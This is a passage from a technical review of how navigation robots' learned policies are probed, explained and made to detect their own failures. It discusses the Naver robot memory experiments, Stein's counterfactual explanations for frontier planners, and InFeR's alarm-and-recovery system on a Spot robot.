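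The probe could read much more from the agents that drove to coordinates. It could tell whether spaces were free in every direction, including behind the agent, but it could do this with untrained networks too. Dwivedi and colleagues traced the result to a sensor that gave the distance and direction of the target. When they replaced its readings with noise, only spaces in view were easy to read. When they blanked out the images instead, spaces behind the agent were the easiest. This is probably because a change in the distance to the target means the agent has just moved, so the space it came from must be free. A probe can detect this even if the network has learned nothing about obstacles.

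A record of successful and blocked moves can be enough to build a map. In 2023, Wijmans and colleagues reported that blind agents learned to navigate simulated homes, and that another network could reconstruct maps of the homes from the agents' memory. The agents sensed only their own movement and the direction and distance of the goal. This result is an important precedent for the later studies because a blind agent cannot read the walls from its current image.

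### When memory and sensors disagree

A recurrent policy can estimate its position in two steps. It predicts where its last action should have taken it, then corrects the prediction with the latest sensor reading. The Kalman filter, a standard method in robotics, does this explicitly. In its simplest form,

estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_r²)

where σ_p is the typical error of the prediction and σ_r that of the reading. Suppose a robot predicts that it has moved 1.0 metre, with a typical error of 0.1, while its wheels report 1.3 metres, with a typical error of 0.2. Then K is 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, and the best estimate is 1.06 metres. If the wheels start to slip and their typical error rises to a metre, K should fall to about 0.01. A network that had never met such slipping in training might keep using 0.2, and every metre of false reading would then shift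 its estimate by 20 centimetres.

Some experiments by Janny and colleagues come close to placing a false memory in the robot and comparing it with correct sensor readings. In simulation, they either added errors to the odometry or changed how the robot responded to commands, so that a prediction based on training would be wrong. To put these changes on a common scale, they measured the average distance between the robot's paths in the altered and original simulators over 1,000 five-second sequences of actions. For the same distance, odometry errors reduced success the most, and changes in the robot's response time and damping reduced it almost as much.

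The researchers take this as a sign that the policy has learned to predict and correct. However, a simpler policy could produce the same result by learning reactions suited to the usual readings and delays, without predicting anything. A more specific test would make the odometry gradually less reliable within an episode and check whether its influence on the robot's estimated position declines, as the formula requires.

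They also trained a new policy on varied motion and gave it the simulator's true settings as an extra input. It regained up to about 30 percentage points of the success rate lost when the robot's response changed. Missing information about the robot's own motion therefore seems to explain part of the loss, although some of the gain could come from the new policy's practice with such changes.

The clearest case of a harmful memory came from the real robot. The researchers normally clear its memory when it comes within two metres of the goal. When they did not, success fell from 100% to 40%, which they attribute to the robot stopping too early. But clearing the memory also requires a new starting point for the goal's coordinates, so either change could explain the difference. The old memory may have contained a wrong position, or the network may have estimated the remaining distance poorly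 from coordinates measured from a distant starting point. Clearing the memory while keeping the old coordinates would help separate these explanations.

Poor localization produced the same kind of failure. When the researchers replaced the laser-based position estimate with one from camera images, the robot succeeded in only 6 of 14 episodes, down from all 14, and they link the drop to the robot not stopping precisely enough. This is surprising because their attribution tests gave most of the credit for performance to odometry and the depth scan, and much less to the localization estimate. In those tests, they corrupted the inputs one at a time and also computed Shapley values, which average each input's effect over different combinations of the others. The results don't strictly conflict, because the camera replacement and the attribution tests corrupted the estimate in different ways. But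 someone relying on the attribution scores might have thought the localization estimate was safe to replace.

These experiments explain fairly well why the robot sometimes stops in the wrong place. They do little to explain why it failed every time on one route, failures that Janny and colleagues blame on poor long-term planning.

### Does the policy use what the probes find?

A probe may find information that the policy does not use, and this objection applies to most of the results so far. The Naver study answers it only for the memory as a whole. The researchers erased the real robot's memory at regular intervals, giving it the goal's coordinates again each time. The success rate was 100% without erasure, 85% with erasure every 30 seconds, 80% every 10 seconds and 75% every 3 seconds. The researchers report that the robot lost track of what it had explored and got stuck.

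The effect may be smaller than it looks. Janny and colleagues give the number of test routes as 14, but rates of 85%, 80% and 75% are possible with 20 episodes, not 14. If the robot with erased memory drove all 20 routes of the main test, the fairer comparison is with its usual 92.5%. Erasing the whole memory also doesn't show which part the robot needed. It might have been the map, the plan, or just a record that it had already tried a particular door.

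Dwivedi and colleagues altered the agent's memory more selectively. They used Shapley values to find the memory units that contributed most to each probe's predictions, then fixed those units at their average activity while the agent navigated. They measured success and path efficiency, which gives each success less credit the longer the agent's path is relative to the shortest one.

In the object-searching agent, removing 10 units linked to the target's visibility greatly reduced path efficiency, while removing 50 random units had little effect. Removing the units linked to free space ahead reduced efficiency less, and success rose, possibly because the agent explored more. In an agent that drove to coordinates, removing 50 of the units linked to free space had almost no effect, even though probes could read obstacles from that agent's memory. A probe can therefore find information that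 the policy does not need.

This evidence is not conclusive, however, because other units may have held the same information about obstacles. The agent also coped with the loss of 50 random units, which suggests that its memory stores many things more than once. The Shapley values rank units by their usefulness to the probe, and the policy may rely on different ones. A stronger test would remove units until a newly trained probe could no longer find the obstacles, and then examine the agent's behaviour.

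A probe's labels can also be misleading about which quantity an agent needs. Removing the 50 units most useful for reading the agent's distance from its starting point reduced success almost to zero. But six of these units were also among the most useful for reading the distance to the target, and removing only those six caused a drastic drop in success. The agent needed the distance to the target rather than the distance from its starting point.

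In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) tested whether putting information into an agent's memory would improve its navigation. The agent moved through 10 × 10 mazes with about 30% of the squares blocked, and saw only the 3 × 3 area around it. Each time it reached the goal, it restarted the same maze but kept its memory, a list of 128 numbers, so it could take a shorter path next time. In 10,000 new mazes, it reached the goal 96% of the time, and its final paths were close to the shortest possible.

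The researchers turned each path into a small image and compared it with the agent's memory using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds weights u for the memory units h and weights v for the image pixels r that maximize the correlation between h·u and r·v, then looks for further pairs. The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.8. Some correlation is unavoidable, since the memory produces the actions and the actions produce the path. A control network that gave the right actions but was otherwise random also matched the path images in the first few pairs, after which its correlations dropped sharply. The evidence that training produced a richer record of the path therefore comes from the later pairs.

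Jin and Jia then changed these combinations of units. Their introduction reports that disrupting the combinations doubled the length of the agent's paths and halved its success. The detailed results measure something else, the number of steps before the agent settled on a successful route:

| Change to the memory | Typical steps to settle |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| Insert the memory from the best path | 50 |
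| Insert it, but randomize everything except the key combinations | 50 |
| Insert it, but randomize the key combinations | 250 |

The second and third rows are strong evidence that the agent uses this part of its memory, because inserting it saved about 200 steps of exploration. In the last row, randomizing the key combinations removed the benefit of the inserted memory but didn't make the agent slower than normal, which is a less dramatic effect than a halving of success. The results don't show what the key combinations represent, which might be a map of the maze or merely a series of turns that happens to work in it.

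In ForageWorld, Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared agents with and without a recurrent network, and with and without the position objective. The comparisons show that memory and training to track position improve performance. But each comparison is between agents that were trained differently, so it doesn't show whether an agent uses particular contents of its memory. Intervening on the position record inside a single agent would show whether that agent used it to choose its next food patch.

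### Tracing one detour through the robot's memory

Janny and colleagues describe one episode in enough detail to show what an explanation would require. People were blocking a door on the robot's route. The robot first went south to look for another way, then tried to go north but could not find a way past some glass panels. Eventually it returned to the blocked door, took a different door nearby and reached the goal. The episode counts as a success, but with less time, the same detour could have made it a failure.

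The first question is whether the robot ever saw the obstacle. Its sensors had probably registered the panels by the time it was searching for a way through, since it must have been close to them then and the maps read from its memory usually include transparent walls. But it may not have seen them before it turned north. In that case, going north was reasonable exploration given the information it had, and the only mistake to explain is how long it stayed there.

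Next, a researcher would check whether the panels could be read from memory during that time. The mapping probe could test this, but its good performance across many episodes doesn't guarantee a correct reading at this moment. The researchers did examine the network's estimate of its future reward, which it computes from the same memory. The estimate fell when the robot left the blocked door, was negative at the panels, and jumped when the robot turned back. The memory therefore contained some sign that the robot was doing badly. The estimate guides training but plays no part in choosing actions afterwards, so it is in effect another probe, and it doesn't give the obstacle's location.

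The last step is to change that part of the memory and see whether the action changes. One would restore the robot's memory and sensor readings from a moment when it was still searching, edit the memory so that the mapping probe decoded a solid wall ahead, and rerun the policy. If the robot turned back at once, a weak or missing record of the panels would be a likely cause of the delay. If it kept searching despite a clear record, misuse of that record would be a more likely cause. Erasing the whole memory every few seconds cannot distinguish these cases.

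The route that always failed is harder to diagnose. The robot had to drive much farther than the straight-line distance to the goal, and the researchers found that it made many poor decisions along the way. They judged those decisions against a planner that had the building's floor plan. As with the full-state player in Battleship, the robot may have done worse only because it had less information. A person steering the robot using only its sensor readings would be a better comparison.

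None of the four studies takes an individual failure through all three steps. Dwivedi and colleagues and Jin and Jia did carry out the third step in a general sense, by changing selected parts of an agent's memory and finding that its behaviour changed, but they measured the effect over many episodes, not in individual failures. Dwivedi and colleagues also read the memory while the agents followed a person's path, so the collisions they recorded were not the agents' own mistakes. The test would probably be easiest to complete with the maze agent, which failed to reach the goal in about 400 of the 10,000 new mazes. Jin and Jia already have a way to insert a memory from a successful path, and doing so just before the agent goes wrong in those mazes would show how many of the failures a better memory could prevent.

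## A planner that explains its estimates of unexplored rooms

To find out why the Naver robot kept searching beside the glass panels, a researcher would have to probe its memory and then show that the policy uses what the probe finds. A researcher could instead build a policy that bases every decision on a few numbers with a known meaning. Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, builds such a policy for a simulated robot that crosses a building it has only partly mapped.

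### How the planner chooses where to explore

The robot knows the goal's coordinates and has an accurate map of everything it has seen. A boundary between free space on this map and unseen space is called a frontier, and the robot must choose which frontier to explore next. In a 2021 blog post of the same title, Stein gives the example of a goal about 100 metres to the left, with a classroom on one side and a hallway on the other. Most people would follow the hallway, because the classroom is probably a dead end.

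To make this kind of judgement, a neural network looks at a panoramic image recorded when the frontier first came into view, together with the directions of the frontier and the goal. It estimates three quantities:

- P_S, the probability that the space beyond the frontier leads to the goal;
- R_S, the expected distance from the frontier to the goal if it does;
- R_E, the expected distance the robot will spend exploring and turning back if it does not.

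A planner then computes the expected cost of each frontier a:

Q(b, a) = D(b, a) + P_S(a) R_S(a) + (1 − P_S(a)) [R_E(a) + min Q(b̃, a′)]

Here b is the robot's current knowledge, and D is the distance to the frontier through mapped space. The last term is the Q of the best remaining frontier a′ after a has failed. b̃ is the robot's knowledge at that point, when it is standing at a and knows that a is a dead end. The robot heads for the frontier with the lowest Q and recalculates as it sees more of the building.

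This is a drastic simplification of planning with a full belief. *Learning Augmented, Multi-Robot Long-Horizon Navigation in Partially Mapped Environments* (2023), which extends the planner to several robots, points out that the full calculation would take an enormous amount of computation and require a probability distribution over possible buildings. Stein, Bradley and Roy (2018) introduced the simplified version in *Learning over Subgoals for Efficient Navigation of Structured, Unknown Environments*. In simulations based on real floor plans, the simplified planner's expected cost was 21% lower than that of an optimistic planner, which takes the shortest route assuming all unseen space is open.

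As an example, a robot can choose between two doors. Door A is 5 metres away, with R_S = 10 and R_E = 8. Door B certainly leads to the goal, at a total cost of 30 metres, and we assume that this cost is the same from the robot's present position and from door A. Writing P for door A's probability of success, its expected cost is

5 + 10P + (1 − P)(8 + 30) = 43 − 28P

The expected distance through door A is less than 30 metres when P is above about 0.46. If the network estimates P at 0.6, the expected distance is 26.2 metres, and the robot chooses door A. It then travels 15 metres if the door leads to the goal and 43 if it does not.

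As long as the map is accurate and the steering works, the robot will eventually reach any reachable goal, because it keeps trying frontiers until none are left. When this planner fails, it is therefore usually by taking a long detour.

### Telling bad luck from a wrong estimate

If the robot chooses door A and finds it blocked, it travels 13 metres more than it would have through door B. The choice was still a good one if 0.6 was the correct probability. An auditor (a person who reviews the robot's decisions) might mistake the bad outcome for a bad choice and make the robot always take door B, which would raise its average travel distance from 26.2 to 30 metres.

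If the true probability was only 0.3, door A has an expected cost of 34.6 and the robot should have taken door B. One blocked door is weak evidence that the true probability was 0.3, because this outcome occurs 40% of the time if the estimate is correct and 70% of the time if the true probability is 0.3. An auditor who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability that the estimate was wrong at about 64%.

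A better test is to collect many doors for which the network estimated about 0.6 and count how many led to the goal. Out of 20 such doors, we would expect 12 if the estimates are correct and 6 if the true probability is 0.3. If only 6 led to the goal, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because the chance of 6 or fewer is less than 1% when the estimates are correct. An auditor with the floor plan can include doors that the robot never opened. Small errors near certainty matter most for rare failures, but they are much harder to detect. It takes roughly 500 doors to distinguish an estimate of 0.99 from a true probability of 0.97.

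Estimates can pass this test and still leave out useful information. Suppose doors with a glass panel lead to the goal 90% of the time, doors without one 30% of the time, and the two types are equally common. A network that ignores the glass and gives every door 0.6 will be right on average, but the robot will enter many doors it could have recognized as poor choices.

In *Improving Reliable Navigation under Uncertainty via Predictions Informed by Non-Local Information*, Arnob and Stein (2023) created a case of this kind with their J-Intersection maps. The robot starts near a red or blue area, turns a corner and reaches a fork between a red hallway and a blue one. The hallway that matches the starting area's colour leads to the goal. An estimator that receives only information from around each frontier can do no better than give each hallway a 50% chance of leading to the goal, even though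 the robot recorded the starting area's colour a few moments earlier. Arnob and Stein compared this estimator with an otherwise similar graph neural network that passes information between connected places on the map.

| Average cost | J-Intersection | Parallel hallways | University buildings (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic planner | 303.03 | 205.93 | 44.98 |
| Local estimator | 323.46 | 236.47 | 47.93 |
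| Graph network | 204.85 | 141.37 | 40.80 |
| Planner with the full map | 204.85 | 108.37 | 31.77 |

With the graph network, the robot took the correct hallway in all 100 J-Intersection trials. This shows fairly clearly that missing information caused the local estimator's detours, since the robot had the colour on its map but the estimator never received it. The graph network also helped in the parallel hallways, where the robot had to discover by trial and error which colour of room was a passage and then remember it.

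In the university buildings, the local estimator performed worse than using no learning. This is consistent with the better results from single images in Stein's experiments, because Arnob and Stein's estimators received only a few numbers about each place, such as whether it was a room or a hallway.

### Asking why the robot did not choose another door

Stein's explanations are counterfactual. They state how the estimates would have had to differ for the robot to make another choice. The auditor names a frontier h that seems better than the robot's choice c, and the program computes

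ΔQ = Q(b, h) − Q(b, c)

This is positive as long as the robot prefers c. The program then follows these steps:

1. Calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would change ΔQ.
2. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that reduces ΔQ fastest.
3. Recompute the estimates and repeat until ΔQ falls below zero, at which point the robot would choose h.
4. Compare the new estimates with the original ones and put the most important differences into prepared sentences.

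In the two-door example, ΔQ is 30 − 26.2 = 3.8. Changing only P gives the explanation that the robot would have taken door B if door A's estimated chance had been below 46% instead of 60%. An auditor who knows that door A opens into a classroom might conclude that 60% was far too high.

Raising R_S from 10 to just over 16.3 would also reverse the choice, as would raising R_E from 8 to just over 17.5. The change the program reports depends on how easily the network's weights can change each estimate. An explanation therefore describes a change that would have reversed the decision, but the estimate it changes may not be the one that was wrong.

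A robot with a dozen frontiers has 36 estimates, too many for a useful explanation. Stein therefore ranks them by how much each contributes to the fall in ΔQ after one small adjustment. For an estimate σᵢ, this is

αᵢ = (∂ΔQ/∂σᵢ) ∇σᵢ · ∇ΔQ / ‖∇ΔQ‖

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The program can be restricted to the four most important estimates, in which case it ignores the gradients that pass through the others. The other estimates still shift somewhat, because all of them come from the same weights. The four reported changes might therefore not be enough to reverse the decision if the rest stayed fixed.

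In one maze example, a green path on the floor marked the only route to the goal, but a poorly trained robot went elsewhere. According to the explanation, the robot would have taken the green path if it had given that route a higher chance of success and the route it chose a lower one. This matches how a person would describe the error, but it does not explain why the network gave the green path a low probability.

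### Training by the same procedure

Stein also trained the network with a version of this procedure. An optimistic planner first drove 1,000 routes in each environment. At every step, an oracle with the complete map recorded which frontier was on the shortest route to the goal. During training, the oracle takes the auditor's place. For each recorded decision, the program makes one small adjustment that lowers the cost of the oracle's frontier relative to the best alternative, then moves to another decision. To generate an explanation, the program repeats such adjustments on one decision until the choice changes.

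The quantity that training reduces is a rescaled form of ΔQ, which can be written as

L = √(1 + ln(1 + e^ΔQ))

This loss term is nearly flat when the robot prefers the oracle's frontier by a wide margin, and it rises slowly when the robot is very far from choosing that frontier. Close decisions therefore have the most influence. Two further terms train the network on which frontiers led to the goal and penalize impossible values, such as negative distances.

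The argument for this design is that explanations are hard to grade directly, but route lengths are easy to measure. If the adjustments behind the explanations contained no useful information, a network trained on them would plan badly. Stein tested the trained planners on 1,000 new routes in the maze with the green path and 1,000 in simulated university buildings, which were based on more than 100 real floor plans and had clutter added.

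| Planner | Maze: average distance | Buildings: average distance | Saving in buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, no learning | 19.45 | 46.70 | n/a |
| Learned, without the explanation step | 19.17 | 44.34 | 5.1% |
| Trained by explaining, all estimates | 14.94 | 43.52 | 6.8% |
| Trained by explaining, four estimates | 14.94 | 42.46 | 9.1% |

The large advantage in the maze partly reflects how the comparison was set up. Labels showing which frontiers lead to the goal would be enough to learn the maze task, so Stein reduced their weight by a factor of 40 for all the learned planners. The buildings are a fairer test, and there the improvement over ordinary learning is modest. Each planner was trained only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

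These results support the claim that the adjustments are useful for training a planner. Stein did no experiments with human auditors, so the results do not show whether the adjustments help a person understand the robot.

### Correcting the worst routes

An explanation can also serve as a correction, because the program has already found weights that produce the auditor's preferred choice. If the auditor accepts the change, the robot keeps the new weights for the rest of the route.

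Stein tested this on the 50 building routes, out of 1,000, where the four-estimate planner did worst compared with the optimistic one. The oracle again served as the auditor and made one correction per route, at the start of the longest stretch where the robot's choices differed from its own. Without corrections, the robot travelled 124.24 on average, compared with 85.05 for the optimistic planner. Corrections based on four estimates reduced the robot's average to 93.77 and succeeded on 37 of the 50 routes, while corrections based on all the estimates reduced it to 92.81 and succeeded on 43. Some corrections failed because the gradients became too small to change the decision, or because the new estimates were impossible.

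The four-estimate corrections reduced the average distance over all 1,000 routes by 3.6%. The average distances imply a total saving of about 12.3% over the optimistic planner. Stein reports 12.7% by adding the 3.6% to the original 9.1%, but the percentages cannot be added because the 3.6% is relative to the learned planner's shorter distance.

Both figures depend on hindsight, because the experiment selected routes that were known to have gone badly and the oracle knew the best frontier in each case. Some of these detours may have been bad luck under reasonable estimates, like the blocked door at P = 0.6. A correction would shorten that route but could make the robot perform worse elsewhere. The robot used each set of corrected weights only for the rest of one route, so the experiment does not show whether the corrections would help in other buildings.

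A useful control would be to send the robot to the oracle's frontier without changing the network's weights. If the robot then did as well as it did with the corrected network, the benefit would have come from being told where to go. If the corrected network did better, the new weights must also have improved the robot's later decisions.

### The price of readable estimates

We can tell why this planner chooses a frontier because, by design, images affect its choice only through P_S, R_S and R_E. We don't need a probe to find these numbers, and we know the planner uses them.

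This restriction seems to reduce performance only slightly, at least under favourable conditions. *Comparison of Model-Free and Model-Based Learning-Informed Planning for PointGoal Navigation* (Li, Debnath and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of the planner in simulated scans of real buildings. With an error-free map, the planner reached the goal in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 89.0% for DD-PPO, an end-to-end policy that uses no explicit map. DD-PPO also took somewhat shorter routes, but it needed 2.5 billion training images, compared with about 230,000 for the planner's estimator.

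When the planner built its map from its own sensors, success fell to 82.0%, because the mapping program sometimes marked free space as blocked. Even with the perfect map, failures usually happened because the program steering the robot got stuck in a narrow passage. An explanation based on P_S would not help in either case, since the robot may have chosen the right frontier for the right reasons. The optimistic planner succeeded in 87.5% of episodes with the same perfect map, so better estimates of unseen space had little effect on the success rate there, although they shortened the routes.

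The estimates may also differ from the quantities they are named after. Training rewards good choices, and in the two-door example, any P above 0.46 leads to the same choice. Stein acknowledges that good performance may require the network to "cheat", for example by giving artificially high probabilities so that the robot doesn't miss a possible route. A door with an estimate of 0.9 might then lead to the goal only half the time, and an auditor who took the number literally would misjudge the robot. Counting outcomes over many doors would show the discrepancy, but correcting it might make the routes longer.

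The planner's formula can also be wrong even when all its estimates are accurate, because it assumes that exploring beyond a frontier reveals that whole part of the building and that unseen regions do not connect with one another. In a building with many loops, a robot that enters door A might come out beside door B.

The network that turns an image into an estimate is still opaque. An explanation can trace a detour to an estimate of 0.8 for a classroom door, but it can't show whether the network failed to detect the desks, detected them but gave them no weight, or responded to the colour of the walls. Finding out requires the methods used to explain other networks, or an experiment that changes what the robot sees.

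### Choosing among estimators in an unfamiliar building

Paudel and Stein (2023) ran such an experiment in *Data-Efficient Policy Selection for Navigation in Partial Maps via Subgoal-Based Abstraction*. The paper studies the case where a robot has several estimators, each trained in a different kind of building, and does not know which one suits the building it is in.

One estimator was trained in mazes where a green path on a grey floor led to the goal. Its average cost was 150, compared with 206 for the optimistic planner. When the path was grey and the floor green, its cost rose to 483, while the optimistic planner's was 194. In simulated offices, swapping the wall colours of rooms and hallways raised another estimator's cost from 443 to 642. These are averages over many maps, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation for the increases. The experiments show that the estimators relied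 on colour, which became misleading after the swaps.

Trying each estimator in turn would eventually reveal the best one, but the cost of a single trip varies so much between maps that this takes many trips. A standard method, the upper confidence bound bandit, gives each policy a score based on its average cost C̄ and favours policies that it has seldom tried. Paudel and Stein add information from replay. After each trip, a program uses the recorded map and images to work out where the robot would have gone with each of the other estimators. This gives an approximate lower bound on what the trip would have cost. If C̄_lb is the average of these bounds, the robot next uses the policy with the lowest value of

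max(C̄_lb, C̄ − c √(ln k / n))

where k is the number of trips so far, n is the number that used this policy, and c controls how readily the robot experiments.

Suppose the robot crosses a maze with the optimistic planner at a cost of 190, and replay shows that the green-path estimator would have led to a cost of at least 450 in the same maze. The robot can then avoid that estimator without having used it. Replay also makes the comparison fairer because it evaluates both policies on the same map. Replay works with this planner because the estimates depend on an image of the frontier, so the robot can substitute an image taken from a nearby position for one it never took.

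Over 100 trips, the best version of the method reduced cumulative regret by 67% to 96%, depending on the environment. Cumulative regret is how much worse the method performed in total than if it had used the best policy from the start. In the offices, however, the large reductions depended on possibly false assumptions about unseen shortcuts. With a bound that allowed for any possible shortcut, the reduction was only about 12 to 14%.

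The method also assumes that the policies don't change. In *Multi-Strategy Deployment-Time Learning and Adaptation for Navigation under Uncertainty*, Paudel, Xiao and Stein (2024) let some policies keep learning between trips and replayed each updated policy on the old trips, so that poor early results would not count against it permanently. In the maze with a grey path on a green floor, this reduced cumulative regret by 57% compared with the earlier replay method.

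Their results also help to separate wrong estimates caused by unfamiliar images from those caused by familiar colours with a new meaning. One of the learning methods altered new images to look like those from training. It worked in the grey-path maze, where it learned to swap the colours back. It failed in a maze where a blue path led to the goal and green paths led to dead ends, the reverse of training, because the images already looked like the training images and altering them didn't help. The estimator needed to learn the new meaning of the colours, and policies trained from scratch on the new trips eventually did so.

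### Using a language model to estimate the probabilities

In the most recent work, *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments* (Paudel, Khanal and colleagues, 2026), a robot looks for an object in a home. It knows where the furniture is but not what each piece holds. A language model estimates the chance that, for example, a wallet is on a particular dresser, and the planner combines these estimates with travel distances.

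The researchers compared this with asking the language model directly where to search next, given the distances between rooms. In 150 simulated homes, the best version of the planner reduced travel by 11.8% with GPT-5 as the language model and by 7.6% with Gemini 2.5. In one real apartment, a robot using the planner travelled about 15 metres per search instead of 21, averaged over only five searches.

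The advantage depended on the quality of the estimates. When the prompt left out the description of the home and an example answer, the planner's average travel distance with Gemini rose from 216 to 266, which was worse than letting the model choose directly. The researchers therefore used replay to choose among combinations of prompts, models and search strategies. This reduced cumulative regret by 33.8% over 100 searches compared with the standard bandit. The change of prompt shows that missing context caused much of the extra travel, but it does not show how the language model uses that context to estimate probabilities.

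## A camera-guided robot that detects and classifies its failures

Stein's explanations help an auditor review a detour after the robot has made it, but a robot working alone has to detect trouble while it is still driving. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) modify camera-guided policies so that they raise an alarm on unfamiliar inputs, mark the part of the image that triggered the alarm and choose a response. They first posted the work as Fare in October 2025 and revised it in November 2026.

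The policies learn by imitation from 30 hours of recordings in which a person steered a robot along indoor and outdoor paths. These recordings contain no failures, so Wang and colleagues treat a failure as an out-of-distribution situation, meaning one unlike the recordings. This is only an approximation, because some unfamiliar sights are harmless, such as a new poster on a wall, and a robot can also take a wrong turn at a junction that looks like hundreds of others.

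### Making unfamiliar images stand out

A policy of this kind has an encoder, which turns an image o into a list of numbers z, and a decoder, which turns z into an action a. InFeR adds two small layers between them and retrains the whole network from scratch. The encoder then gives a mean and a variance for each number in z instead of a single value, and InFeR samples z from the resulting distribution q(z | o) during training.

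The training objective is the variational information bottleneck. In its ideal form, it maximizes

I(A; Z) − β I(Z; O)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards z for predicting the demonstrated action. The second penalizes z for each detail of the image that it retains, and β sets the size of the penalty. In a hallway, the position of the walls is worth keeping because it affects the steering, but the pattern of the carpet usually isn't.

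These quantities are too hard to compute for camera images, so training maximizes a substitute, averaged over the recordings:

E[log p(a | z)] − β KL[q(z | o) ‖ N(0, 1)]

The first term is ordinary imitation. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far q is from a fixed distribution where every number in z has mean 0 and variance 1. If the encoder gives means μᵢ and variances σᵢ², this divergence is

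½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

Training keeps the divergence small on the recordings, so a large divergence on a new image suggests that the image is unlike those recordings. InFeR uses the divergence as its detection score. Suppose z consists of two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 0.8. An image with means of 0.5 and −0.3 scores about 0.26, while one with means of 3 and −2 scores about 6.6.

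However, training includes no unfamiliar images, so the encoder never learns to map them far from the fixed distribution. An obstacle that the encoder confuses with clear floor would get a low score. A familiar scene that requires a rare manoeuvre might get a high score, because z has to carry more information to specify the action. Only experiments can show how often either case occurs.

### Setting the threshold for an alarm

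To decide which scores are high enough for an alarm, Wang and colleagues use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from examples of normal behaviour:

1. Cut recordings that the policy did not train on into segments of equal length, and compute the score at every step.
2. Use some of the segments to find the average score at each step.
3. For each remaining segment, record the largest amount by which its score exceeds that average.
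4. Choose a margin that a fraction 1 − α of these amounts stay below. The robot raises an alarm when its score exceeds the average by more than this margin.

If new segments resemble the ones used to set the threshold, at most a fraction α of them should produce a false alarm. With α at 5% and ten-second segments, that allows false alarms in 18 segments per hour. Reducing this to one per hour requires an α of about 0.3%, and the higher threshold may miss more failures. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, and it may not hold in a new building with different lighting.

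### Locating the trouble and responding to it

InFeR locates the source of an alarm with Grad-CAM, an attribution method. The last layer of the encoder contains a set of feature maps Aᵏ, each a coarse grid laid out like the image. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight wₖ, which is the average effect on the score of a small increase in the map's values. The heat map is then

M = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ)

The Grad-CAM heatmap is bright where the feature maps that raise the score are active. Averaging over the grid can dilute the effect of a small object, which covers only a few positions. A variant called Grad-CAM++ gives each position its own weight and located the trouble noticeably better in tests on recorded images.

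A recovery program divides the heat map into left, centre and right. If the left or right side is bright, the robot turns toward the opposite side. Otherwise it backs up by replaying its recent actions in reverse. If the alarm continues after a set number of attempts, the robot asks a person for help.

Wang and colleagues tested this program on four types of failure:

- In a sensor failure, the camera images turn black, and the robot should ask for help.
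- A blocked path may be a local minimum, such as a cluttered corner that a few moves can escape, or a dead end that requires a long detour. The robot should free itself from a local minimum and ask for help in a dead end.
- When a moving obstacle suddenly appears at close range, the robot should stop, move away from it and then continue.
- An infeasible image goal is a picture of a place that the robot cannot reach from nearby. The robot should ask for help.

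The robot does not identify these types of failure. It has only an alarm and a rough direction, and it treats a failure as unrecoverable if its attempts to recover do not stop the alarm. It therefore makes the same request for help whether it has reached a dead end or its camera has broken, and whoever responds has to work out which occurred. Alarms built on sparse features, discussed alongside the robot arms, could in principle give a more specific description.

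### Results on recordings and on a real robot

The detection test used 180 ten-second recordings from new places. Half showed normal driving. In the other half, a sensor failure, blocked path or close moving obstacle appeared after eight seconds. Wang and colleagues compared InFeR with detectors separate from the policy, such as autoencoders, which flag an image as unfamiliar when they reconstruct it poorly. A version of InFeR built on DECISION, a recurrent path-following policy, did best by a clear margin.

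The paper describes the detector's false alarms as relatively few, but reports them as curves over a range of thresholds rather than as a single rate. The 90 normal recordings were also too few to establish a very low rate. By the 3/N bound, even a detector with no false alarms in those recordings might raise one in up to 3.3% of ten-second periods, or about one every five minutes. In at least one recording, the DECISION version raised its alarm too early, in response to furniture such as chairs and tables.

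Detectors trained on images alone detected failures about as well as those also trained on actions, but they were worse at locating them in the image. In front of a closed door, InFeR's heat map highlighted the door, while an image-only network's map highlighted the floor's texture. This supports the idea that learning to predict actions makes the encoder respond more to features that matter for driving.

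The researchers then installed the system on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. They used DECISION and GNM, a policy that drives towards the place shown in a goal image. They ran 20 trials of each failure, and in each trial the failure began after about eight seconds of normal driving. In the table, "handled" means the robot detected the failure and then either recovered or correctly asked for help. The last column shows the results for a version of DECISION that ignored the heat map and chose its recovery actions at random.

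| Failure | GNM: detected / handled | DECISION: detected / handled | DECISION with random actions: handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 |
| Infeasible image goal | 20 / 19 | n/a | n/a |
| Dead end | n/a | 20 / 19 | 15 |
| Local minimum | n/a | 20 / 15 | 11 |
| Close moving obstacle | 18 / 14 | 18 / 17 | 11 |

Detection succeeded in all 20 cases, but a sample that small is still compatible with missing up to about 14% of such failures. Recovery was less reliable. False bright spots in the heat map sent the robot back into some of the local minima it was trying to leave. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the recovery program a memory or smoothing the heat map over time. GNM's poorer results with moving obstacles may be due to its coarser feature maps.

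DECISION handled 51 of 60 failures with the heat map and 37 of 60 without it, excluding sensor failures, where no action could restore the camera. In dead ends, the map also shortened the average time from alarm to outcome from about 20 seconds to 11.

These results show that the map often gives useful guidance, but not that the highlighted object would have caused the original policy to fail. An alarm near a railing could mean that the policy does not detect railings, or that it detects them but never learned to avoid them. The policy could also have avoided the railing without the alarm. One could test this by replacing the highlighted region with ordinary background and checking whether both the score and the chosen action change.

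Retraining had little effect on DECISION's normal performance. Its success rate stayed at 90% on one task and fell from 90% to 80% on another, which could be a difference of one run if there were only ten. The longest test was a 300-metre route through a cluttered indoor plaza and a park. The robot got stuck in clutter and in a corner, and headed towards a type of railing it hadn't seen in training, but it recovered each time without human help. This is encouraging, but one route can't establish how often the system would fail over longer distances.

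### Getting lost among familiar-looking places

Wang and colleagues chose failures that were likely to look unfamiliar, but a robot can also fail when every image resembles its training data. *VLD* (2025) describes a policy that often fails this way while searching for the place shown in a goal image.

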